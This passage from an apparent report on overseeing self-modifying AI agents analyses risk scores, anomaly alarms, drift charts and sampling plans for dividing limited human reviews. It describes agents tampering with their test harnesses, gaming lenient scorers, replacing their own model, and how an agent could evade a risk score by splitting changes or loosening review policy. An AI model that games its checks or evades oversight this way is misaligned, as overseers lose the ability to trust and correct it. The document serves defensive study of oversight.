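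6. Automatic validation runs. The diff then lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

The threshold is stricter for diffs written by people, and only the safest 5% qualify by default. Each part of the company can adjust the settings. One organisation has in effect switched off the Diff Risk Score for diffs from bots and relies on the language model.

#### What a score like this could find

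Adams and colleagues give an example setting at which the score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If a score did as well on the running example, it would flag 200 of the week's 2,000 changes, including 12 of the 20 bad ones. People can read only 100 of the flagged changes. If they chose those 100 at random, they would on average see six bad changes and recognise 4.8 of them, six times the 0.8 they would recognise in a random sample of the whole list. They would probably do better still by reading the 100 with the highest scores.

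That is a big improvement, but even with a score this good, only 6% of the flagged changes would be bad, so reviewers would read about 16 good changes for every bad one. Another eight bad changes would be among the 1,800 that the score did not flag, and nobody would review those. If one of those eight was the week's disaster, its chance of review would have dropped from 5% under random sampling to zero.

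It is also unclear whether anyone could build such a score for an agent. Meta can check its predictions against a history of incidents across a very large codebase. A team that watches one agent and recognises five bad changes a week would have about 250 examples after a year. Most of them would probably be minor, and the agent may have changed a lot since it made the early ones.

#### What the revert and incident rates show

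By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs, up to about 25,000 a day, and landed 331,720 of them. The diffs it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other diffs and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold so that the safest half of diffs could qualify instead of the safest quarter. The approval rate for eligible diffs then reached 60%.

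RADAR picks diffs because they look safe, so those diffs should have fewer problems whoever reviews them. Suppose a system passed half of all diffs, and the other half contained 98% of the diffs that cause incidents and 75% of the diffs that people later revert. The half it passed would have 1/49 of the other half's incident rate and a third of its revert rate. Sorting alone could therefore produce ratios like Meta's, so these figures don't prove that human review of such changes is unnecessary or show what human reviewers would have caught.

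The low incident rate does limit how much Meta can have lost. If unread diffs cause incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate, reviewers could have prevented at most that fiftieth. Adams and colleagues add that experts examined every incident, and the experts apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Still, the published rates cover all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including some 200,000 that it did not land, so the rate for diffs that landed unread could be somewhat higher.

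A revert also requires somebody to notice a problem and trace it to a change. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may fix a fault without reverting the diff or declaring an incident. This limitation matters more for an agent's changes to itself. When models rewrote expert skills in Chen's experiments, benchmark scores declined gradually and nothing crashed. A company that tracked only reverts and incidents might have recorded no problem.

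The change of threshold is also weaker evidence than it looks. The paper describes safety as stable after the move to the 50th percentile, but its revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 diffs together, so readers can't compare the periods before and after the move. Other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

Meta could settle much of this by sending human reviewers a random sample of the diffs that pass every stage of RADAR and counting how many they reject. Until someone does this, the figures support only the narrower conclusion that automatic sorting can separate out a large group of code changes that rarely cause visible failures. That is still encouraging for anyone who wants to spend their reviews on the remaining changes.

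### How the Claude Code team assigns reviewers

Meta's system mostly decides whether a person needs to review a change, while the team behind Claude Code also decides how many people should review it. Wang described the team's process in October 2026. Before an engineer or agent proposes a change to the shared code, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent that has not seen the earlier work reviews the result. Once proposed, the change must pass more automatic tests. Several agents then search for bugs in parallel and other agents vote on the findings, while a separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.

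A classifier then rates the risk, which determines whether the change needs approval from no person, one person or two. A person must always approve changes to certain files and folders. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that control the automatic tests among these, and says that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Requiring human approval for the auto-updater and the test files is a good model for a self-modifying agent, because they control how new versions reach users and how the team decides that a version is good enough.

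After approval, the tests run again on the latest code. Employees use the change first, usually with a switch that can turn it off quickly, and then the team releases it gradually.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. But the number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, there would be 20% more reverts. The lower share is still an achievement at that speed, but users are affected by the total number of bad changes.

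It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from how the team assigns reviewers. *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026) suggests that the team may have become better at giving agents low-risk work, or that the switches and gradual releases may contain failures before they become visible incidents. The model that writes the code may also have improved over the summer. The article doesn't give separate revert rates for changes with zero, one and two approvers, which would be the most useful figures for judging the classifier.

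One person's approval can also mean less than it appears to. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved, and that human can be the author. An engineer who asked Claude for a change and wants to ship it is not the best person to find fault with it.

#### When every checker is the same model

Claude writes most of the team's changes and also does the automated reviewing. paddo objects that several copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, however many of them vote. As evidence, paddo cites 51 reviews in which another company's model examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug would have counted a refund twice.

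These numbers come from one developer's projects, and paddo acknowledges their weaknesses. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings, some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and about a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. But even a much smaller effect would matter, because a low risk score and a clean automated review seem like two separate reasons to skip human review, when they may be closer to one if the same model produces both.

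InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) notes that working this way also leaves nobody on the team with a complete picture of the code. An experienced engineer might once have known that a small edit to one file would affect six others. If nobody knows this any more, the classifier's judgement about which changes affect other parts of the code becomes more important and harder for people to check.

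### Which changes people skip without a score

Most open-source projects have no formal risk score, but their maintainers still choose which changes to read. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that these choices depend heavily on the type of change. Projects skipped human review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactoring (rewriting code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the figures were between 8% and 14%.

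When an agent improves itself in a loop, its tests determine which changes survive, so one weakened test could let through dozens of bad changes over the following weeks. A change that weakens a test therefore belongs near the top of a ranking by expected harm. Skipping changes to tests makes some sense in ordinary software, where users never run the tests and a bad one doesn't crash the product. Meta counts added tests as safe when it uses a language model to read a diff, but to protect its testing infrastructure, it also bars runbooks with "test" in their names from landing changes without a person involved.

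The figures by type may already be out of date. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the overall share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for changes by people. They warn that some of their trends reverse under other reasonable analytical choices. For example, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40% of its changes, and it is debatable whether to count that developer as a reviewer or as the author.

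The records are also hard to interpret because maintainers can inspect a change without leaving a comment, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out. In the projects it covers, 71% of agents' changes had some recorded review, but for 58% of those changes, all the reviewers were other agents.

Maintainers do not seem to give agents' changes more attention on their own when those changes affect deployment, even though a mistake there can take down everything at once. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) compared agents' changes to application code alone with changes that also altered the deployment setup. In one dataset, the share with an outside review was 72% for application code alone and 73% for changes to both. In the other, it fell from 53% to 36%, although that drop was on the border of statistical significance. The changes to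 both that merged without any outside comment or review typically did so in about half an hour. A simple rule that sends every deployment change to a person might improve on maintainers' judgement.

Anthropic's product lets a team write rules like that. In *Claude Approvals*, a policy file can require two people for billing code and one for test data, and when several rules cover the same change, the strictest one applies. A rule can also use the number of lines changed, who proposed the change, or a model's answer to a question about the change's risk. A team can first run the policy in an observation mode, which shows how it would treat each change without blocking any. This is an easy way to find out whether 100 reviews a week would be enough.

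### How a risk score fails

A score built from past failures is good at finding similar failures. The Diff Risk Score mainly predicts production incidents, which people notice because a service stops working. If an agent edits its own instructions so that its reports no longer mention failed attempts, the service keeps running, and engineers may even receive fewer complaints. A score trained on incidents would have no basis for rating this edit as dangerous, however accurate it is on the changes Meta cares about.

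Applying a score designed for ordinary software to a self-modifying agent creates a more basic problem, because the agent's standing instructions, memories and skills are text files, much like documentation. RADAR's language model classifies documentation updates as safe, and people seem to agree. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) examined 1,997 proposed documentation changes, about three-quarters of them by agents, and found that developers accepted 87% of the agents' line edits, often with little follow-up. A score trained on ordinary repositories could therefore rate a rewrite of the agent's security rules as a routine documentation improvement.

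Rare disasters are difficult for a related reason. If an agent has never exposed customer records, there is no example to learn from. People can write a rule that sends every change to access permissions to a reviewer, as Anthropic does for billing, but this only works for dangers somebody has thought of. The coding agent in Irregular's experiments replaced its own model during routine maintenance, and a team might not have thought to write a rule for that.

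#### When the agent can change its own score

An invoice's recorded value is useful to an auditor only if the company can't lower it to avoid attention. If a company records a $10,000 debt as $100, an auditor using monetary unit sampling is a hundred times less likely to look at it. In its guide, the AICPA therefore asks auditors to take special care where they expect understatements. Similarly, an agent that proposes a change usually controls much of what goes into its risk score, including the change's length, its description, and the files it touches.

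The simplest way for an agent to exploit this is to split a change. If a person reviews every change of more than 200 lines, the agent can submit a 600-line change as four changes of 150 lines. Monetary unit sampling is less vulnerable because the auditor samples dollars rather than invoices. Splitting a $5,000 invoice into five of $1,000 leaves the total number of dollars the same, so on average the auditor draws as many of them as before, and adding worthless invoices doesn't dilute the sample. Risk scores would give the same protection only if the scores of the parts added up to the score of the whole. They often won't, since four edits can each look harmless but together remove a safeguard.

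A good record can also mislead when an agent's next change is unlike its earlier ones. Meta's 60-day check is reasonable for a runbook that does one narrow job, because its next change will probably resemble its last. A general agent might make thousands of harmless formatting edits, qualify for a relaxed threshold, and then make a very different kind of change under the same name. The record would be more informative if people kept a separate one for each type of change and started a new one whenever the agent's model or main instructions changed.

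A risk score that works well at first may get worse as the agent adapts to it, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. In a loop that keeps whatever works, low-scoring changes that take effect immediately can start improving the agent's results while high-scoring changes wait two days for a reviewer. If the agent builds on the changes already in effect, it will tend to produce more low-scoring ones. Some of these will be safer, but others will merely have the features that the score treats as safe. Reviewers who read only high-scoring changes would have no way to notice that the score had become less reliable.

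People can make the score harder for the agent to influence by computing it outside the agent's reach, from the actual differences between files instead of the agent's description of them. They can also protect the rules. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* classifies the script that defines high risk as high-risk itself, so a person has to approve any change to it. *Claude Approvals* reads its policy from the main version of the code, so a proposed change can't loosen the rules that apply to it. But an agent that can merge into the main version could loosen the policy in one change and use the looser policy in the next, unless the policy file is on the list of paths that always need human review.

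## What do alarms for unusual changes catch, and what gets past them?

A risk score covers kinds of failure that somebody has recorded or thought to list. An alarm for unusual changes works without such a list. It compares each change with a record of the agent's normal changes and sends it to a reviewer if it is very different. For example, it could have flagged the model replacement in Irregular's experiments, because routine maintenance doesn't normally produce a new set of weights.

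An alarm for unusual changes misses bad changes that are common. If an agent regularly rewrites its instructions so that its reports leave out failed attempts, another such edit looks normal. Most unusual changes are harmless, so reviewers also have to sort through false alarms. Even so, reviewing the changes flagged by a fairly accurate alarm would find many more bad ones than reviewing a random sample of the same size. Alarms are least likely to catch a decline that happens in many small steps.

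### Two kinds of alarm

Some alarms check the change itself. The simplest measures its size, and flags a 5,000-line edit from an agent that usually writes 20 lines. Another compares the change with the task, since an agent asked to fix a date format has no obvious reason to edit the file that stores its test scores. These alarms take little computation and work before anyone runs the new version. But a harmful edit can be tiny. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a mostly harmless change to an agent's harness in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with a fixed value of 1.0.

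Other alarms react to the measured effect of a change. People run the old and new versions of the agent on the same requests and look for differences. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple statistic for this:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request and g_t(x) is what version t of the system does with it, such as answering, declining to answer or passing it to a person. D is the probability that two consecutive versions do different things with the same request. If a new memory changes what the agent does with six of 500 test requests, D is 1.2%, and a reviewer can examine those six. Some of the changes may be improvements. D also does not count a right answer that becomes a wrong one, because the agent answers in both cases, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

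The agent shouldn't write these tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites research in which tests written by a self-improving system favoured a new version that did worse in a protected evaluation.

### How many of the flags are right?

Suppose an alarm flags 90% of bad changes and 5% of good ones. In the running example, it flags 18 of the 20 bad changes and 99 of the 1,980 good ones, so 15% of its 117 flags are correct. People can review only 100 changes. If they pick those at random from the flagged ones, they see about 15 bad changes and recognise 12, compared with the 0.8 they would catch by picking at random from the whole list. More than five out of six reviews are still of good changes.

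The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)),

where b is the base rate, r is the share of bad changes the alarm flags and f is the share of good changes it flags. When b is 1%, there are 99 good changes for every bad one, so f matters a great deal. To keep the total within the budget, this alarm would have to flag no more than about 4.1% of good changes. If the agent improved and made only two bad changes a week, there would still be about 102 flags, and 100 of them would be false. The number of flags also grows with the number of changes. An agent that made 4,000 changes a week at the same base rate would set off the alarm 234 times.

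Wang and colleagues measured how well alarms work on self-modifications. They took real changes that three self-improving systems had made to their own harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol then inserted pairs of edits into these changes, with one edit that tampered with the system and one harmless edit in the same place with the same apparent purpose. The researchers asked several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol itself, to find the tampering. Auditors told what sort of thing to look for are not pure anomaly alarms, but the same arithmetic applies to them. The table applies their measured rates to the running example, assuming that the rates hold for whole changes and that people read up to 100 flagged changes, chosen at random.

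| Alarm | Bad edits flagged | Good edits flagged | Flags per week | Share of flags that are right | Bad changes people catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 117 | 15% | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 60% | 3.2% | 75 | 16% | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79% | 6.2% | 139 | 11% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6.3% | 140 | 11% | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 9.3% | 201 | 9% | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 9.4% | 203 | 8% | 6.6 |

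The two auditors that detect the most tampering help reviewers catch the least, because their extra false alarms use up the available reviews. Grok 4.6 misses two in five bad edits, but reviewers catch more with it than with any other auditor in the table and have 25 reviews left over. For a team with few reviewers, a low false alarm rate therefore matters more than a high detection rate. This order could change if an auditor also ranked its flags by confidence.

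These rates may be worse than in practice, since the harmless edits were deliberately similar to the tampering and ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. But real changes often contain many edits, and any of them could set off the alarm. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the published records of real systems, it flagged tampering in 63% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 74% of those of HyperAgents. Some of these flags must be wrong. But if most are right, tampering is common in such systems, and an alarm that flags two-thirds of all changes does little to help reviewers choose which ones to examine.

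### Improvements that look too good

A sharp rise in a test score can be suspicious. Real improvements to an agent that already works well tend to be modest, while a change that interferes with the test can raise the score straight to the maximum.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent from October 2026 with an alarm for unusually large gains. The agent can edit its own prompts, tools, skills and memory. The kernel, a part of the system that the agent can't edit, tests each edited version on two sets of tasks. It accepts an edit only if neither score falls by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost is at most 1.5 times what it was before. If the gain is above 0.3, the kernel holds the edit until a person has reviewed it.

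This is a sensible precaution, but there is no evidence yet that it works. The kernel graded only one edit that the system derived itself, a set of four lessons from earlier runs. The edit raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but it doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected it. The alarm could not have sounded, because its threshold was a gain of 0.3 and even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 0.073. No agent that already scores above 0.7 can trigger it. A team could instead set the threshold as a share of the remaining room for improvement, or compare each gain with the usual gain.

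Ganesan did find gaming in the part of the system where agents work on research problems rather than on themselves. Agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single iteration. In a task to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, an agent got from five parameters to one by writing the other four into the program as constants. In a task about quantum error correction, an agent submitted something that wasn't a valid code and scored 0.813 through partial credit, while the best genuine solution scored 0.80. That gain of 0.013 is too small to trigger an alarm for large gains.

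In two of the four cases, the agents described the exploit openly in their own reports, and Ganesan recommends reading such reports as a low-effort way to detect gaming. Reviewers can also compare a gain with the work behind it. The audit in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a language model, starts with signals such as unusually high reward for little work. It then examines each run in context and confirms gaming only if a specific action explains the signal.

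Suspicious gains may also be too common for an alarm to single out the worst. In an experiment in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents repeatedly rewrote code to raise a visible score while researchers tracked a hidden score closer to the real goal. On one benchmark, 74% of the attempts raised the visible score without raising the hidden one, and on another 47% did. The researchers also had agents check their own work for gaming, either at random moments or whenever the visible score reached a new best. Both triggers reduced gaming on the first benchmark in some settings, by about 17 to 19 percentage points, but neither helped consistently on the second, so a new best score was not clearly a better trigger than random timing. An independent reviewer might have done better with either trigger, since the agents were judging their own work.

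### Repairs that break something else

An alarm can also check for side effects. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system in which one alarm prompts an agent to change itself and a second test determines whether the change stays. No person reviews the changes, but the experiment shows what such a test can find.

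While the agent works, a separate program scores each step from 0 to 1 for progress and coherence. The first alarm sounds in either of two situations:

- The agent goes ten steps without improving on its best score by at least 0.02, and that best score is below 0.5.
- The score falls more than 0.15 below its best.

Tracking how the scores change over time avoids false alarms early in a long task, when a low score may only mean that the work is unfinished. The program then checks the latest step for a more specific failure, such as a wrong tool call, and saves the session as a test case if it finds one. The agent can read the warning and write itself a rule, such as to check a file's path before deleting anything.

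The program then tests the new rule by replaying up to three earlier failures of the same kind with the rule in force, along with up to two protected cases, which are sessions where something had gone well. The rule passes if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 on at least one failure and no score on any case drops by 0.05 or more.

Tayebati and colleagues ran agents with and without the system in 16 matched pairs, using four models on four sets of tasks that included app use, command-line work and customer service. The average task score was higher with the system in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. In the largest comparison, the average score was 0.701 without the system and 0.723 with it.

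The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system rejected 1,062. Replay decided about 800 of the proposals, passing about 420 and rejecting 383. Of those rejected, 172 failed to fix the problem that prompted them, and the other 211 fixed it but made something worse that used to work. So one in three of the rules that fixed their target also caused damage elsewhere. A test that only checked whether the original problem was gone would have accepted all 211. A person reading the rules might have accepted many of them too, because a rule can look sensible and still cause trouble in a task the reader isn't thinking about.

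The count of 211 could be too high or too low. The replay must have missed some damage, because each test included at most two protected cases, which were not chosen for relevance. But agents' behavior varies between runs, so some of the drops may have been due to chance. A test of five cases with four scores each makes 20 comparisons. If each score had a 2% chance of randomly dropping by 0.05, about a third of harmless rules would fail. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeating a replay gives the same verdict.

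The experiments also had no comparison group that kept every proposed rule, so the higher task scores may not be due to the test. When replay wasn't possible, the system checked only whether the failure returned in the next three sessions, and it used no protected cases. It had to rely on this weaker check throughout the four command-line runs and rejected nothing in them.

The most important limitation for oversight is that the system assumes the agent isn't adversarial. The agent can't edit the test or the saved cases, but the system doesn't defend against an agent that stores its new behaviour somewhere else, manipulates the scoring or writes a rule whose harm the scores don't measure. The scores measure how reliably the agent completes tasks, so a rule that made it more careless with private data could pass.

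Stricter tests also reject good changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents learning from simulated trading and compared an open policy for accepting updates with a strict one that checked for improvement and side effects. The checks cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The tests were no better at predicting performance on new tasks under the strict policy, which was safer mainly because it accepted fewer updates. Sending doubtful cases to people instead of rejecting them could recover some of the lost improvements but would require more reviews.

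Some damage may be acceptable if the gain is large enough. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a condition that guarantees an overall improvement. Let Z be the share of tasks the agent currently fails, and let δ be the largest average change that people allow on the tasks it gets right. The average score gain on the failed tasks, multiplied by Z, must exceed (1 − Z)δ. As the agent improves, it therefore becomes harder to show that a change which disturbs its existing abilities is worthwhile. If δ is 0.05 and the agent fails 20% of its tasks, the average score on those tasks must rise by more than 0.2. If it fails only 5%, the average score on those tasks must rise by more than 0.95.

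### Slow drift

A test with a margin of 0.05 accepts a loss of 0.04 every time, so small losses can add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that becomes 1% less compliant with safety rules in each generation. No single step looks alarming, but after 50 generations compliance has fallen by about 40% (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6).

Tayebati and colleagues saw something similar in one of their runs. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna at first scored 0.017 higher than the same agent without the system, but by the last quarter of the tasks it scored 0.016 lower. Over the same period, the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70, and each rule had passed its own test. The rules may have contradicted each other, or there may have been too many for the model to attend to. Another check, which reran all the saved cases with all the active rules, did not prevent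 the decline. It covered only earlier failures and was set to detect a drop of 0.05 on a single case, while the loss was smaller and spread over many tasks.

This is only one of five runs for which the researchers report such a breakdown, and three of the five improved over time. At least one of five runs would show a decline this clear by chance about 10% of the time.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers let agents collect memories from harmless tasks only, then tested whether they would carry out harmful requests. All seven models became less safe. GPT-4o, for example, carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks before it had any memories and 51% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the content of the memories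 was responsible. The memories described how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse. A reviewer who read them one by one would have had no reason to reject any of them. Retrieving more memories made the agents even less safe, and no model recovered its original level of safety. The models are old by now, and newer ones may be more robust.

#### Adding up small losses

One remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed baseline, such as a saved copy from the start of the month, instead of the version just before it. If each change lowers the test score by 0.2 percentage points, an alarm for drops of more than 2 points between consecutive versions never goes off. With the fixed baseline, the same alarm goes off at the 11th change.

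A fixed baseline works less well for an agent that first improves. Suppose an agent gains 10 points and then starts losing 0.2 points per change. It has to lose all 10 points and another 2 before the alarm sounds, which takes 61 changes. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this problem. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), people use it both in quality control and to detect drift in machine learning. It keeps a running total:

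S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the loss after change t, and k is the size of loss that people are willing to ignore. The total starts at zero and never falls below it, so gains made while the total is zero don't offset later losses. With a loss of 0.2 per change and k = 0.1, the total grows by 0.1 each time. An alarm set to sound above 2 therefore sounds at the 21st change, when the total reaches 2.1. By then the agent has lost 4.2 points. An agent that makes 2,000 changes a week around the clock reaches that point in under two hours.

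The choice of k affects how quickly the chart catches a decline. If the loss is 0.05 per change and k is still 0.1, the total stays at zero however long the decline lasts. Noise in real measurements would eventually set off the alarm, but this can take a very long time. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses the chart to decide when to retire an agent's stored memories, cites work noting that the delay can exceed the usual time between false alarms.

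The example also assumes exact measurements. If an agent succeeds about half the time, its score will vary by around 5 points from one set of 100 tasks to the next. An 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 points between two versions would require nearly a million test tasks for each version, while a loss of 4.2 points would require about 2,200. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, but they remain far apart. Drift is therefore much easier to detect by comparing versions that are many changes apart.

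The chart can also track human judgements. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes charting how often clinicians disagree with an automated judge on randomly chosen cases, which could reveal that the judge has become unreliable. For an agent, the chart would track how often people reject randomly chosen changes that had passed the automatic tests. The running example has fewer than one such rejection a week, so the chart would take a long time to reveal anything except a large deterioration.

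### Comparing the whole agent with an earlier version

Some harm is visible only in the combined effect of many changes, so reviewers should sometimes compare the whole agent with an earlier version. Reviewers who looked only at the newest changes would also miss older problems. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents produced. Some apparent tampering from the first ten iterations was still present after 80 to 100. The final agents had an average of 3.5 such problems in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in HyperAgents.

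Comparing two versions of the whole agent can be fairly quick, because later changes overwrite many earlier ones. The agent whose performance declined in Tayebati and colleagues' experiment had about 70 active rules near the end. One person could read them together in an afternoon and look for contradictions between them, which nobody could find by reading each rule alone. The reviewer should also see how both versions respond to the same requests, starting with those where the outcome changed. How often to do this depends on what else the budget has to cover.

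It is not obvious which earlier version of an agent to compare it with. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that keep learning. An agent that has learned a new job should differ from its original version, but a comparison with last week's version may miss a decline that began months ago. Keeping several saved versions lets people compare the agent with both old and recent ones.

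Accumulated changes can also improve an agent's behavior. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured how often successive versions of a self-rewriting agent gamed their tests on 38 new tasks. The rate fell from 55% in the original to 39% and then 32%, even though the system had never selected for this. The researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible, so this effect, too, was visible only when they tested whole agents. The fall from 39% to 32% is a difference of only three tasks and may be due to chance.

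People also need to choose measures that would reveal the harm. MGH CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for finding symptoms in medical records. For a symptom that only 3% of patients had, it reached 95% accuracy while finding none of the patients who had it. Adding a second AI agent to steer the process made performance less stable. Letting the process finish and then picking the best version from its whole history prevented the failure. This small study covered only three symptoms, but it suggests that when a comparison shows an agent has got worse, restoring an earlier version may be safer than asking for more corrections.

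## How should a fixed number of reviews be divided among the three methods?

Reviewers who read the changes that have the highest risk scores or set off an alarm find far more bad changes than reviewers who choose at random. But they learn nothing about the changes they don't read, which are most of them. A team can get some of the benefits of both approaches by using some of its reviews on suspicious changes and the rest on a random sample of the others.

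The best split depends on whether the team mainly wants to find bad changes or to measure how many remain, because different reviews suit each purpose. If the agent's risk score has no track record, an even split is a reasonable start. The team can move reviews towards high-risk changes as it learns more about the others, but every change should keep some chance of being reviewed.

### Two groups and one budget

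Suppose a risk score divides the week's 2,000 changes into a high-risk group of 200 and a low-risk group of 1,800, and 15 of the 20 bad changes are in the high-risk group. Statisticians call such groups strata, and reviewers can sample each stratum at its own rate.

If reviewers ignore the score and draw 100 changes at random, they see one bad change on average. If they instead review 80 high-risk changes and 20 low-risk ones, they read 40% of the high-risk group and about 1.1% of the low-risk group. They see about six bad changes, nearly all from the high-risk group, and recognise 4.8 of them.

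The 20 low-risk reviews seem like a waste, since in about 95% of weeks they include no bad change. A clean result is also weak evidence that the low-risk group is safe. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 20 clean reviews are consistent with up to 14% of the group, or 250 changes, being bad. The reviewers don't know that the true number is five.

With an even split, reviewers see about 3.9 bad changes a week, and if all 50 low-risk reviews are clean, the limit falls to about 6%, or 105 changes. Moving 30 reviews to low-risk changes therefore cuts the limit by more than half, but reviewers see a little over two fewer bad changes a week. If the low-risk reviews stayed clean for ten weeks and the agent's rate of bad changes held steady, the limit would fall to 1.5% with 20 reviews a week and 0.6% with 50.

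### Why targeted review alone goes blind

Suppose the team gives all 100 reviews to the high-risk group and retrains the score every month on the reviewers' verdicts. The agent then starts writing 30 memories a week with instructions to leave failed attempts out of its reports. These memories get low risk scores because they look like ordinary notes. Nobody reviews them, so the training data includes no verdicts on them, and they get low scores again after the score is retrained.

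This problem is called selective feedback. People learn outcomes only where they look, and then use those outcomes to decide where to look next. The problem gets worse if the team counts every unreviewed change as good when it retrains the score, because the training data then includes many examples that label these memories as safe.

A few random reviews can break the loop. If reviewers check 20 randomly chosen low-risk changes a week, they have about a 66% chance of recognising at least one of these memories within four weeks. If they check 50 a week, the chance is 93%.

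The US tax authority, the IRS, avoids selective feedback by keeping two kinds of audit separate. Each year it audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns, along with others that look suspicious, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It trains its risk score only on the random audits, so the score's own choices don't affect its training data.

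Every change to an agent should have a minimum chance of being reviewed, which is 1.1% under the 80/20 split. This minimum has to hold for each change, not just for the group on average. If a reviewer draws 20 low-risk changes and swaps the dull ones for others, dull changes have no chance of being reviewed.

### Correcting for uneven sampling

Reviewers who see six bad changes in 100 reviews might conclude that 6% of the week's changes are bad, which would be 120. That is six times the true number, because they read far more of the high-risk group than of the low-risk group. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. It counts each reviewed change as one divided by its selection probability:

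T = Σ y_i / π_i

Here T is the estimated number of bad changes on the whole list, y_i is 1 if reviewers find change i bad and 0 if they don't, and π_i is the chance that change i was chosen for review. The sum includes only the reviewed changes. Under the 80/20 split, a high-risk change has an 80/200 chance of being reviewed, so it counts as 2.5 changes, while a low-risk change has a 20/1,800 chance and counts as 90.

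In a typical week, reviewers find six bad high-risk changes and no bad low-risk ones, so the estimate is 6 × 2.5 = 15. In about one week in 18, they also find a bad low-risk change, which raises the estimate to 105, seven times as large. Over many weeks the estimate averages 20, the correct value. With an even split, the weights are 4 for high-risk changes and 36 for low-risk ones. Reviewers then find a bad low-risk change in about one week in eight, and it raises the estimate only from 15 to 51.

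A team that sees its estimate jump to 105 should look for similar changes and draw a larger low-risk sample the following week. One bad change in 20 low-risk reviews is consistent with anything from about two to about 450 bad changes in the group, so the estimate is too uncertain to justify either panic or dismissal.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad change they see. If they catch only 80% of them, the team has to divide the estimate by 0.8. The team also has to record each change's selection probability when it makes the draw, because it can't work out the weights later from a list of the reviewed changes.

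### The most precise split

A team that only wants the most precise estimate can use Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives each stratum a share of the reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its members vary:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

Here n is the total number of reviews, N_h is the number of changes in stratum h, and S_h is the standard deviation of their verdicts. For a yes-or-no verdict, S_h is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the stratum's changes that are bad. In the high-risk group p is 7.5%, so N_h S_h is about 53. In the low-risk group p is 0.28%, but there are nine times as many changes, so N_h S_h is about 95. Neyman allocation therefore gives 36 reviews to the high-risk group and 64 to the low-risk group.

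The table compares this with the other splits. The last column is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true number, 20.

| High-risk and low-risk reviews | Bad changes seen | Limit on bad low-risk changes if all low-risk reviews are clean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 7.5 | None | No estimate possible |
| 80 and 20 | 6.1 | 14% | 22 |
| 50 and 50 | 3.9 | 6% | 15 |
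| 36 and 64 (Neyman) | 2.9 | 5% | 14 |
| 100 drawn from the whole list | 1.0 | About 3% of the whole list if all 100 are clean | 19 |

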